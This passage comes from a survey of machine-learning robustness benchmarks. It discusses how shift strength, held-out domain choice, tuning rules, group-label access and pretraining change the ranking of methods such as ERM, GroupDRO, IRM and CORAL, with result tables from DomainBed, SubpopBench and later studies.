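On the CNN, CAD leads Mixup by 0.9 points at the fourth level but trails it by 5.4 at the fifth and 10.6 at the sixth. The first difference is within the spread between models, so it is fairer to say that the two start out tied and Mixup then takes a clear lead. On ResNet-50, the gap between ERM and SD similarly grows from 0.4 points to 21.7. The network also matters, since VREx beats ERM at all three levels on the CNN but loses to it at all three on ResNet-50.

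Choosing models by their accuracy at the fourth level favors that level, which probably exaggerates the drops that follow. However, a developer with only mildly shifted data would have to choose models this way. Training on more noise levels narrowed the differences between the best models at each level and reduced the advantage of the specialized algorithms over ERM.

Li and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image drove the predictions. The ERM model relied on local details, which noise quickly destroys, while the CAD model relied more on the overall shape of the digit. Both classified clean digits almost perfectly, so a clean test set could not have distinguished them.

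### Training on strong shifts

Training on clean data plus the strongest shift available avoided this problem on NoisyMNIST, where models trained on heavy noise also handled milder noise well. On RotatedMNIST, training on upright digits and digits turned by 80° did not guarantee good results at the angles in between, and could do worse at the smallest angles than training on upright digits alone. With two training domains, each gets half of the 60,000 images, so some of the drop at small angles may come from having fewer upright digits.

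LowLightCIFAR10 showed both patterns. Adding photographs from the fifth level of darkness to the training data made models robust to milder levels. When the added photographs came from the tenth level, accuracy fell under mild shifts and even on clean photographs. Whether a strongly shifted training domain helps therefore depends on the task and the strength of the shift.

### CLIP under mild but unfamiliar noise

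In the same study, Li and colleagues tested CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on a very large collection of captioned images. They kept its features fixed and trained only a linear classifier on them. CLIP matched networks trained from scratch on clean digits. At the mildest noise level, the ResNet-50 version of CLIP trailed those networks by over 40 percentage points more than it did on clean digits. Under rotation, the pretrained models were only slightly worse than networks trained from scratch at mild and moderate angles, and much better at large ones.

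Li and colleagues suggest that noise of this kind is rare in CLIP's training data, whereas rotated objects are common. The networks trained from scratch could also adapt all their layers, while CLIP could adapt only its last, so the comparison changes two factors at once. On noisy and low-resolution photographs of 15 bird species from ImageNet, networks pretrained on ImageNet were more robust than CLIP, and their lead grew with the shift. However, they had already seen those species in pretraining. Testing only at a mild shift would have missed most of that difference.

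### Later studies of shift strength

*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to more realistic changes. It used an image generator to apply 14 shifts, eight of style and six of weather, to 100 ImageNet classes at five strengths, then tested more than 40 classifiers and ranked them by how much accuracy each one lost. For cartoon style, the order of the architectures was the same at every strength. For painting style, a standard vision transformer (ViT) did best at low strength and worse than the others at high strength. A benchmark with only mildly painted images would therefore have ranked ViT first, although its relative error, averaged over all shifts and strengths, was the largest of the five architectures in the main comparison.

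Dünkel and colleagues also recorded failure points, meaning the lowest shift strength at which a classifier mislabels a given image. Failures accumulated gradually under snow, but most failures under cartoon style came at about the same strength, possibly because "comic book" is itself an ImageNet class and the classifiers began predicting it. In a separate test with ten object classes, a ResNet-50's accuracy stayed near 95% up to a weather-shift strength of 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0, so a test that stopped at 1.5 would have shown almost no effect. The generator can change more than the intended factor, so some failures may have other causes.

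*Control+Shift* (2024) uses the slope to summarize the curve of accuracy against the distance of the test data from the training data. Wider coverage in the training data improved this slope, while more examples alone did not. A slope is easy to compare between methods, but it can't show a sudden drop in accuracy or where two curves cross.

The ranking of methods can depend on the direction of the shift as well as its strength. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) compares regression methods on gene data and varies the share of test shifts in directions that the training data did not cover. Anchor regression and DRIG, which protect against the kinds of shift seen in training, did best when there were no new directions. When there were some, both did worse than ordinary least squares, the linear-regression form of ERM, and their errors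 grew as the shift got stronger.

Shifts can also occur together. Jeon and colleagues found that combining shifts typically lowers performance more than a single shift does, with some exceptions. A benchmark that tests only single shifts may therefore make methods look more robust than they are.

### Choosing the domains in Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST shows how much the training domains can affect a result. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) uses the standard version, where the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Each label has its own color, which matches the label for 90% of digits in the domain called +90%, 80% in +80%, and only 10% in −90%, where the link is reversed.

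Whether color is worth using depends on how often it matches the label in the combined training data. Call that share $q$. When shape and color point to different labels, color is right with probability

$$\frac{0.25q}{0.25q+0.75(1-q)},$$

which is above one half exactly when $q>0.75$. If −90% is held out and the training domains are of equal size, $q$ is 0.85. The most accurate classifier on the training data then always follows color, and it scores 10% on the held-out domain. If +90% is held out, $q$ is 0.45, and if +80% is held out, it is 0.50. In both cases the best classifier follows shape and can reach 75%. ERM's results fit this closely, at 10.0% on −90%, 71.8% on +90% and 72.8% on +80%.

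In an appendix, Salaudeen and Koyejo added a fourth domain, either +70% or −80%. The table shows accuracy on the −90% domain after training on the others. They tuned the models on data from the test domain, which is why ERM reaches 26.5% here instead of 10.0%. TCRI, the paper's own method, is designed to separate features whose relation to the label is stable from those whose relation varies between domains.

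| Method | Trained on +90%, +80% | With +70% added | With −80% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of colors that match, $q$ | 85% | 80% | 63% |
| ERM | 26.5 | 16.3 | 52.6 |
| IRM | 51.0 | 43.8 | 51.7 |
| VREx | 49.7 | 19.5 | 59.4 |
| GroupDRO | 26.0 | 36.4 | 71.4 |
| TCRI (HSIC version) | 56.4 | 49.9 | 65.4 |

With the original domains, GroupDRO ranks last of the five methods, 30.4 points behind TCRI. When the −80% domain is added to training, GroupDRO ranks first, and IRM drops from second to last although its accuracy barely changes. The added domain brings $q$ below 0.75, so even ERM should favor shape over color. It also gives GroupDRO a training domain where relying on color fails badly.

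With the +70% domain in training, a classifier that follows color scores 90%, 80% and 70% on the training domains, while one that follows shape scores 75% on each. ERM minimizes the average loss, so it still does better with color. GroupDRO concentrates on the worst domain, where shape is now more accurate than color (75% versus 70%). Its accuracy on −90% rises by 10.4 points but is still far below 75%. This argument does not explain why ERM and VREx fell.

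Salaudeen and Koyejo cite earlier theory in which ERM is hard to beat when the test domain is a mixture of the training domains. A test domain with 10% matching colors is far outside a training range of 70% to 90%, but only slightly outside a range of 20% to 90%. Adding the −80% domain to training therefore means the test no longer requires much extrapolation.

Random guessing gets about 50% in every domain, so scores near 50% are hard to interpret. On −90%, guessing would beat ERM's 10.0% by about 40 points. With +70% added, IRM scores between 43.8% and 54.2% on all four domains, which suggests that it learned little about either shape or color.

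A similar problem appears in the paper's rearranged version of PACS, where drawing style is linked to the label and the link reverses between two domains. ERM gets 31.2% on one of these domains and 97.6% on photographs, while another version of TCRI gets 62.8% and 65.0%. IRM tuned on test-domain data also gets 62.8% on the first domain, with the same small spread, as one would expect if both methods always predicted the more common label.

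### Which domain, and how many

On ordinary benchmarks, too, the best method can depend on which domain is held out. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports results for each held-out style in DomainNet. Two of the methods, GMoE and DynMoE, use the same pretrained network and divide the work among several specialized parts. GMoE leads by 2.3 to 6.4 points on five of the six styles and has the higher average, 47.8% against 45.9%. But on Quickdraw, which contains very simple sketches, DynMoE leads 28.6% to 16.9%, so it is the better choice for that kind of image.

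Nguyen and colleagues also varied the number of training domains while keeping the total number of training images fixed. They combined rotation and color in one set of digits and always tested on upright digits whose color carried no information. They ran CORAL, which makes feature statistics similar across domains, with several penalty strengths:

| CORAL penalty | 3 domains | 7 domains | 9 domains | 17 domains |
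|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 69.4 |
| 100 | 50.8 | 68.9 | 70.1 | 66.5 |
| 500 | 50.8 | 60.0 | 64.9 | 59.8 |

With three domains, every setting performs close to chance, so the benchmark cannot rank them. The strong penalty of 100 is slightly ahead of the weak one with seven domains but 2.9 points behind with 17. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the decline to the network having to discard useful information to make more domains look alike. Each domain also has fewer images when there are more domains, so noisier statistics may contribute.

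### Leaving a domain out or splitting at random

A benchmark designer can also pool examples from several sources and split them at random. Every source then appears in both training and test data, so the score estimates performance on new examples from known sources. Leave-one-domain-out testing, as in DomainBed, instead estimates performance on a new source and prevents a model from scoring higher by recognizing an example's source.

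*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the difference for classifiers that label prompts to language models as malicious or benign. The benchmark combines 18 existing datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Fomin merged two of the datasets because they were so similar, leaving 17. Six contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so for those 11 a classifier can predict the label by identifying which dataset a prompt came from.

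Each classifier is a linear model that takes a language model's internal activations as input. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a malicious prompt gets a higher score than a benign one. It compares five-fold cross-validation, which splits the pooled prompts at random, with holding out whole datasets.

| Language model supplying the activations | Random split | Whole datasets held out |
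|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points. On the random split, the four models score almost the same, and Llama comes last. When whole datasets are held out, Llama comes second, well ahead of both Qwen models. The Llama classifier had an AUC of 0.997 on official test sets drawn from the same sources as the training data, so a fixed test set does not solve the problem if it shares those sources.

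The gap also varies between datasets. On the six with official test sets, accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 points lower when the whole dataset was held out, although the two accuracies compared for each dataset come from different samples of prompts. Single-label datasets do not explain the whole gap, because it still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

Part of the AUC gap may come from how Fomin combined the results. Holding out each dataset in turn produces a separate classifier each time, and pooling their scores treats a given score as equivalent across classifiers, but the best decision threshold varied widely between held-out datasets. However, Fomin chose each language model's layer by its accuracy on the held-out datasets, which makes the held-out results somewhat optimistic. Holding out a dataset also understates the difficulty of a new source if the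 remaining datasets were collected similarly.

A designer with only one collection can create a held-out domain by sorting the examples and reserving one end of the range. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) did this with about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes, in which models predict where road users will move. Under a random split, the average error in the predicted end position was 0.6% higher on test scenes than on validation scenes. When the test set was instead the 15% of scenes with the most road users irrelevant to the recording car, the error was 21% higher. That increase does not come from the split alone, because *ControlledShifts* also deleted these irrelevant road users from the test scenes but not from the training scenes.

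The order of two models, AutoBot and MTR, also changed. Under the random split, AutoBot missed the true end position in 37.5% of test cases and MTR in 42.8%. On the reserved scenes, MTR missed it in 50.1% and AutoBot in 51.0%. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split, so the second difference is too small to establish that MTR is better on the reserved scenes, but AutoBot no longer had a clear lead.

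## Tuning rules and access to group labels

When a benchmark holds out a domain for testing, developers have no validation data that resemble the test data, so they need another source of tuning data. Subgroup benchmarks pose a similar problem because developers can't compute worst-group accuracy on validation data without group labels. A benchmark's rules on what developers may use for tuning can change which method ranks first.

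Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain generalization method is incomplete without a model selection rule. IRM, for example, adds a penalty to ERM's loss, and the penalty's weight is a hyperparameter that Yang and colleagues vary from 0.1 to 100,000 in their search. With a weight close to zero, IRM is almost the same as ERM. IRM is therefore a family of models, and its accuracy depends on the rule for choosing among them.

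Any selection rule rests on an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. Some papers before DomainBed did not describe how they chose hyperparameters, so readers cannot tell whether they used the test data to do so. If two papers tune differently, readers can mistake the effect of tuning for an advantage of the method.

### DomainBed's three rules

DomainBed splits every domain into 80% for training or final evaluation and 20% for choosing hyperparameters. It offers three ways to choose:

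- Training-domain validation pools the 20% portions of the training domains and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. This makes sense if the test domain resembles the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains a separate model without each training domain and measures its accuracy on the missing one. It picks the hyperparameters with the best average and retrains on all the training domains. The assumption is that training and test domains are samples from one larger population of domains.
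- Test-domain validation, also called the oracle, picks the model with the highest accuracy on the 20% portion of the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to benchmark, but it indicates how much a better selection rule could gain. To limit the use of test data, they check only the final checkpoint of each training run.

On Colored MNIST, these rules can select very different settings. With +90% as the test domain, the training domains are +80% and −90%. A network trained on both does best by following shape, and training-domain validation selects such a network. Leave-one-domain-out validation trains on one domain at a time. A network trained only on +80% does best by following color, and then scores 10% on −90%. A network trained only on −90% learns the reverse link between color and label and scores 20% on +80%. Settings under which the networks learn color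 this way therefore average 15%, while a setting under which they learn nothing averages about 50%, so leave-one-domain-out validation selects the latter.

The same problem arises when +80% is the test domain. If the retrained networks also learn nothing, they score 50% on the +90% and +80% domains and 10% on the −90% domain, which averages 36.7%. ERM's reported accuracy on Colored MNIST is 36.7% with leave-one-domain-out validation and 51.5% with training-domain validation.

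For each algorithm and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters. They repeated the whole study three times with new hyperparameters, data splits and starting weights, so their standard errors include variation from the hyperparameter search. Running more than 20 trials did not improve the results significantly. Yu (2024) points out in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that even under this protocol, information about the test data can leak in through the hyperparameter search space.

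### Whether the order changed

The answer depends on which version of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed paper is used. The July 2020 version covers nine algorithms, including ERM, and 45,900 trained networks. The version published at ICLR 2021 covers fourteen algorithms and 58,000 networks. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets for the nine algorithms that appear in both. MLDG simulates testing on an unseen domain during training. C-DANN is a variant of DANN that matches features across domains separately for each label.

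| Method | 2020: training domains | 2020: leave one out | 2020: oracle | 2021: training domains | 2021: leave one out | 2021: oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 | 66.7 | 63.8 | 69.0 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 | 66.7 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 | 63.3 | 60.7 | 66.9 |
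| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 | 67.7 |
| C-DANN | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 | 65.6 | 62.2 | 68.2 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| GroupDRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |

In the 2020 version, CORAL ranks first with training-domain validation, and MMD ranks first with the other two selection rules. IRM rises from eighth place with training-domain validation to second with the oracle, mostly because its accuracy on Colored MNIST goes from 51.8% to 70.2%. Without that dataset, IRM would trail ERM by 1.8 points with the oracle.

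In the 2021 version, CORAL ranks first under all three tuning rules, but the order below it changes. ERM ranks fifth with training-domain validation, seventh with leave-one-domain-out validation and ties for third with the oracle. VREx, one of the five added algorithms, ties for tenth under the first rule, ranks last under the second and ties for seventh under the third.

MMD's fall between the versions is larger than any of these changes. Under oracle selection, it drops from first place among nine algorithms to a tie for last among fourteen, mainly because its accuracy on DomainNet falls from 39.8% to 23.5%. The newer figure has a standard error of 9.4 points over three repetitions, so the runs differed greatly. One unstable result on one dataset can therefore affect a method's rank more than the selection rule does.

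In the 2021 version of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's paper, CORAL leads ERM by 1.8 points with leave-one-domain-out validation, an exception to their conclusion that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point under any of the tuning rules. They found no statistically significant improvement over ERM at the 5% level.

They also compared ERM with earlier published results on four datasets, where ERM averaged 81.9%, against 81.6% for the best competitor on each dataset. This comparison is less fair to the competitors because some of them used ResNet-18, a smaller network than ERM's ResNet-50. In a separate test of ERM, the larger network added about 3.7 points.

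Hyperparameter selection may partly explain the close scores. Most of the algorithms behave like ERM under some hyperparameter settings, for example when the weight of their extra penalty is near zero. Training-domain validation selects settings by accuracy on the training domains, so it may often choose these. A tie with ERM could then mean either that the method's distinctive part does not help or that the chosen settings left it mostly inactive.

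### Choosing a model for the worst group

Developers who want high worst-group accuracy face the same difficulty if their validation data have no group labels. Yang and colleagues tested which available measure is the best substitute. They selected a checkpoint using each of several validation measures recorded during training, then compared its worst-group accuracy on the test set with that of an oracle, the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy on that set. The table gives the average drop in accuracy relative to the oracle, in percentage points.

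| Selection criterion | Six datasets | All twelve datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | −1.8 | −2.4 |
| Highest balanced accuracy | −2.7 | −3.4 |
| Smallest accuracy difference between classes | −2.7 | −5.5 |
| Highest worst-class F1 | −5.1 | −4.5 |
| Highest AUC | −8.4 | −6.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | −15.0 | −10.2 |

Selecting by worst-class accuracy needs only class labels, yet it comes within about two points of the oracle. Its advantage over selecting by overall accuracy is 13.2 points on the six datasets in the main comparison but 7.8 points on all twelve, because several of the others have classes of nearly equal size. On CheXpert, where one class is much more common, selecting by overall accuracy loses 30.9 points and selecting by worst-class accuracy loses 0.4. On MetaShift, where the classes are nearly balanced, the losses are 1.9 and 1.5 points.

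Worst-class accuracy works less well when a class contains a small group whose errors barely affect the class's overall accuracy. Among the six datasets, its loss is largest on CelebA (5.0 points), where a model can be accurate on the blond class overall but still fail on blond men.

### Three levels of access to group labels

Yang and colleagues distinguish three situations, in which developers know the groups in both the training and validation data, in the validation data only, or in neither. When the training data has no group labels, methods that need groups treat each class as a group. When the validation data has none either, developers select models by worst-class accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy.

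GroupDRO weights groups by their loss, so it uses group labels directly in training. If it receives only class labels, it can give more weight to blond people but not to blond men in particular. ERM and JTT (Just Train Twice) ignore group labels in training. JTT trains an ordinary model briefly, adds extra copies of the training examples that this model gets wrong, and trains again. It assumes that most of these examples contradict the spurious correlation.

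The next table compares worst-group accuracy without group labels and with group labels in both the training and validation data. When labels were available, Yang and colleagues also chose models by worst-group accuracy on the test set, to find each method's best possible performance.

| Dataset | ERM | JTT | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 → 69.1 | 71.2 → 72.0 | 73.1 → 78.6 |
| CelebA | 57.6 → 62.6 | 48.3 → 70.0 | 68.3 → 89.0 |
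| CivilComments | 63.2 → 63.7 | 51.0 → 64.3 | 61.5 → 70.6 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 → 66.8 | 65.1 → 69.1 | 64.1 → 76.0 |
| MetaShift | 82.1 → 82.6 | 82.6 → 83.6 | 83.1 → 85.6 |

Access to group labels reverses the ranking of ERM and GroupDRO on two datasets. Without labels, ERM beats GroupDRO by 2.3 points on MultiNLI and 1.7 on CivilComments. With labels, GroupDRO leads by 9.2 points on MultiNLI and 6.9 on CivilComments.

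JTT's accuracy rises by 21.7 points on CelebA and 13.3 on CivilComments, although it cannot use group labels in training. Those gains must come from model selection or from chance variation between runs, and JTT's higher CelebA score has a standard deviation of 10.2 points. Part of GroupDRO's improvement may also come from selection. The small changes for ERM suggest that selection matters less for some methods than for others.

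Other methods also change with the available labels. LISA mixes examples according to their groups, and without group labels its reported results are identical to those of Mixup on all twelve datasets. With labels, LISA reaches 88.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 78.2% for Mixup. DFR retrains its last layer on the validation data, so it also uses the validation labels for training. A benchmark that permits group labels "for validation only" needs to specify whether this use is allowed.

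### Simple balancing against complex methods

Group labels also let researchers balance the training data before running ERM. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tests four balancing methods. Two discard examples until the classes (SUBY) or groups (SUBG) are the same size. The other two keep all the data but sample it so that classes (RWY) or groups (RWG) appear equally often on average.

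They compared these with ERM, JTT and GroupDRO on four datasets. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random hyperparameter combinations and ran each one five times. The main results use worst-group validation accuracy for selection. The last column shows the average when selection uses overall validation accuracy instead, calculated from the drops Idrissi and colleagues report.

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Average with selection by overall accuracy |
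|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| JTT | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| RWY | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| SUBY | No | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 | 45.2 |
| RWG | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| SUBG | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 65.6 |

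On average, RWY beats JTT by 2.1 points, and SUBG trails GroupDRO by only 1.7 points. GroupDRO's lead comes from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, SUBG averages 82.2% and GroupDRO 81.3%.

Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI is different because its spurious correlation is mild. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain one of the negation words, so a model has to learn other features. Making all groups equal in size discards much useful data to fix a small problem, while GroupDRO can adjust the weights more gradually.

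SUBG trains on 56 images from each of the four Waterbirds groups, or 224 of the 4,795 images, and still has the highest score in the table on that dataset. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either these tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the data that SUBG discards.

Discarding data also makes the result depend less on tuning. A network that fits every training example may end up with much the same classifier no matter how the examples are weighted, although researchers have proved this only for linear models. Reweighting therefore depends on early stopping or on weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed neither early stopping nor strong weight decay, RWG lost 12.0 points and GroupDRO lost 10.3, but SUBG lost only 1.5.

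*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a theoretical explanation based on support vector machines, linear classifiers whose boundary depends only on the training examples nearest to it. When features have heavy tails (extreme values are fairly common), a classifier trained on unbalanced data relies strongly on the spurious feature. Discarding examples until the groups are equal in size lowers its worst-group error. One intuitive reason is that a larger group contains more extreme examples, which strongly influence the boundary.

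Selecting models by overall accuracy reverses three comparisons in the table. SUBG overtakes GroupDRO, ERM overtakes JTT, and RWY overtakes RWG, even though RWG uses group labels in training and RWY does not. Every method loses at least 10 points, which supports the conclusion of Idrissi and colleagues that group labels matter more for selection than for training.

How ERM is tuned can matter more than which method is used. ERM reaches 85.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in Idrissi and colleagues' study but 69.1% in SubpopBench, although both use a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The selection rule does not explain the gap, because ERM in SubpopBench also scores 69.1% when Yang and colleagues choose models on the test set. Idrissi and colleagues tried more hyperparameter combinations (50 against 16), tuned weight decay and trained for 360 passes through the data. Yang and colleagues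 trained for 5,000 steps, or roughly 65 to 135 passes, and varied only the learning rate and batch size. A weak baseline may therefore account for much of DFR's 19.9-point lead over ERM on Waterbirds in SubpopBench.

### Comparisons from 2026

In May 2026, Dong and colleagues used MMDG-Bench to compare ERM with eight specialized methods, using training-domain validation throughout. They tested each method with its default hyperparameters and ten random alternatives, then retrained the best configuration with two more seeds and reported the average of all three runs. In total, they trained 7,402 networks.

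The table shows mean accuracy when models train on several domains and use all available input types. MOOSA adds training tasks such as predicting one input type from another. MBCD randomly drops input types and uses a slowly changing copy of the network to guide training.

| Dataset | ERM | MOOSA | MBCD | Best method | Gain over ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens | 63.02 | 67.51 | 67.34 | SimMMDG, 68.09 | 5.07 |
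| HAC | 67.89 | 70.17 | 71.30 | CMRF, 71.41 | 3.52 |
| HUST Motor | 69.90 | 78.23 | 69.14 | MOOSA, 78.23 | 8.33 |
| Sentiment datasets | 65.63 | 66.60 | 62.34 | MOOSA, 66.60 | 0.97 |

Dong and colleagues describe the gains over ERM as marginal and note that no method is best everywhere. For example, MBCD has the highest mean accuracy in two of the four combinations of input types on EPIC-Kitchens but comes last on HUST Motor.

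The gains over ERM are "marginal" only on the sentiment task. Picking the best of eight methods after seeing the results exaggerates the gain, but MOOSA alone beats ERM's mean accuracy in all ten combinations of dataset and input types, by 3.5 points on average. The smaller gains are uncertain because these results come from only three seeds and have no error ranges. Even so, ERM looks easier to beat here than in DomainBed.

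Gupta and Sethi (2026), in *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization*, tested a method that rescales the features from each training domain by a learned number. They compared five versions of it with ERM on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, holding out each dataset's four domains in turn and running four seeds, for a total of 384 training runs. They fixed the hyperparameters and chose checkpoints using only validation data from the training domains.

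The full method scored 1.61 points below ERM on average, with a 95% interval from 3.17 to 0.04 points below. It trailed on all four datasets, by 0.77 to 2.96 points. Gupta and Sethi still do not claim a statistically significant difference. Their main test treats the four datasets as the units and compares the result with all 16 ways to assign plus or minus signs to the four differences. Two of these, all plus and all minus, are as extreme as the observed pattern, so the smallest possible $p$-value is $2/16=0.125$, or 0.25 after correction for two comparisons. Lowering this minimum would require more datasets rather than more seeds.

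One control version kept the method's training procedure but fixed the scaling and switched off the extra loss terms. It scored about 1.7 points below ERM, so the full method's deficit seems to come mostly from the training procedure, which processes each domain separately and limits the size of each update. ERM processes all domains together without such a limit. The code also contained an error that left one of the intended loss terms at zero. Even under equal tuning rules, then, a comparison can mix the effect of an idea with the effect of its implementation.

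The choice of checkpoint had an effect of similar size. The selected checkpoint beat the final one in 20 of the 24 combinations of version and dataset, and the average improvement across all 24 was 0.97 points.

### Strong baseline or unsuitable test sets?

ERM's strength in DomainBed may reflect the test sets rather than a weakness in the specialized methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz raise this possibility themselves, asking why anyone should expect a network trained only on realistic images to recognize cartoons. They note that a developer who needed to classify cartoons could collect and label some. If the training domains do not contain enough information to do better than ERM, every reasonable method will tie with it. A stronger version of this argument is that many benchmarks are misspecified because they reward the correlations that robust methods try to remove.

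Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limit their negative result to the datasets, networks and search ranges they used. They suggest more realistic tasks, such as medical imaging across hospitals and self-driving cars across cities. The MMDG-Bench results are consistent with ERM's rank depending on the task, but they do not settle whether it does, because the methods and networks also differ from those in DomainBed.

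Ordinary test accuracy cannot show why a method failed to beat ERM. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, therefore trace the error on unseen domains to four possible sources:

- The model does badly even on the training domains.
- Its features do not separate the classes in the test domains, so no final classifier of the chosen type could work well there.
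- The features separate the classes within the test domains, but no single classifier works for both training and test domains.
- A suitable classifier exists, but training did not find it.

The largest source of error varied with the method, the dataset, the strength of the penalty and the length of training. On Colored MNIST, most algorithms learned features that were similar across the training domains but different in the unseen one. On Camelyon17, making the features more similar across all hospitals made them less useful for recognizing tumors at the unseen hospital. When Galstyan and colleagues kept the features fixed and trained only the classifier, even basic algorithms improved significantly. In such cases, better test results were possible, but the way the methods trained the classifier prevented them.

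## The effect of pretraining

A benchmark designer can keep a domain out of the data that methods train on, but usually has no control over the data used to pretrain the starting weights. On most of its datasets, DomainBed starts every method from a ResNet-50 pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. If the held-out domain also consists of photographs, the network has already been trained on similar labeled images. Many newer methods start from CLIP, whose training images include drawings and clip art. Scores therefore depend on the starting weights as well as the learning method, and a method can rank high because it preserves what the network learned in pretraining.

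### Testing for leakage from ImageNet

Yu trained models with ERM in two ways to find out how much test accuracy comes from the starting weights. Linear probing trains only the last layer, so it relies heavily on the pretrained features. Fine-tuning trains every layer and makes more use of the training domains. The table compares the two for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with labels. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far a domain's images are from ImageNet's, using features from a neural network.

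| Held-out domain | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | FID from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, photographs | 79.7 | 75.7 | 57.0 |
| Office-Home, art | 64.0 | 61.1 | 62.2 |
| Office-Home, product pictures | 77.7 | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Office-Home, clip art | 50.3 | 51.1 | 92.3 |
| PACS, art paintings | 71.8 | 86.1 | 128.1 |
| PACS, cartoons | 53.8 | 80.4 | 148.5 |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9 | 77.1 | 209.7 |

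Linear probing beats fine-tuning on the three domains closest to ImageNet but trails it by 14 to 31 points on the three farthest away. Yu concludes that ImageNet pretraining leaks information about the test domains. The comparison shows that pretrained features matter, but it can't separate the benefit of exposure to a similar domain from the benefit of features that are useful for images in general.

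Yu then tried self-supervised pretraining, which learns from images without labels. With MoCo-v2 weights, fine-tuning beat linear probing by 13.9 points on Office-Home, which Yu takes as a sign of less leakage. The gap could also arise because a single layer cannot make good use of self-supervised features. With SimCLR-v2 weights, linear probing reached only 7.5%, compared with 53.8% for fine-tuning. The images also remain in the pretraining data even when their labels are not used.

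### How the revised protocol changed the ranking

Yu recommends training from scratch or starting from self-supervised weights, and testing each trained model on several domains. The second change limits what a developer can gain by choosing hyperparameters on test data. If $a_k(h)$ is the accuracy on test domain $k$ with hyperparameters $h$, then

$$\max_h\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_k(h)\le\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_h a_k(h).$$

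The left side uses one setting for all $K$ domains, and the right side picks a separate setting for each. In one NICO++ experiment, tuning on the test data gained 1.26 points over ordinary validation when each domain had its own setting, and 0.72 points when all three shared one. In the other experiment, the corresponding gains were 0.49 and 0.10 points.

Yu then compared ten algorithms on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, NICO++ and DomainNet. The table gives average accuracy, with ranks in parentheses. SWAD averages the network's weights over part of training, and Fishr is one of several methods that encourage some form of invariance across domains.

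| Algorithm | ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | ViT, MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 72.9 (1) | 69.0 (1) | 73.8 (1) |
| CORAL | 70.9 (2) | 67.8 (3) | 71.9 (3) |
| Fishr | 70.2 (3) | 65.4 (8) | 71.8 (6) |
| SagNet | 70.2 (4) | 65.2 (9) | 71.2 (9) |
| Mixup | 69.6 (5) | 66.3 (4) | 71.9 (4) |
| ERM | 69.6 (6) | 65.7 (6) | 71.8 (5) |
| RSC | 69.0 (7) | 67.9 (2) | 72.0 (2) |
| GroupDRO | 67.6 (8) | 64.9 (10) | 71.3 (8) |
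| IRM | 67.5 (9) | 65.5 (7) | 71.6 (7) |
| MMD | 65.8 (10) | 65.9 (5) | 67.0 (10) |

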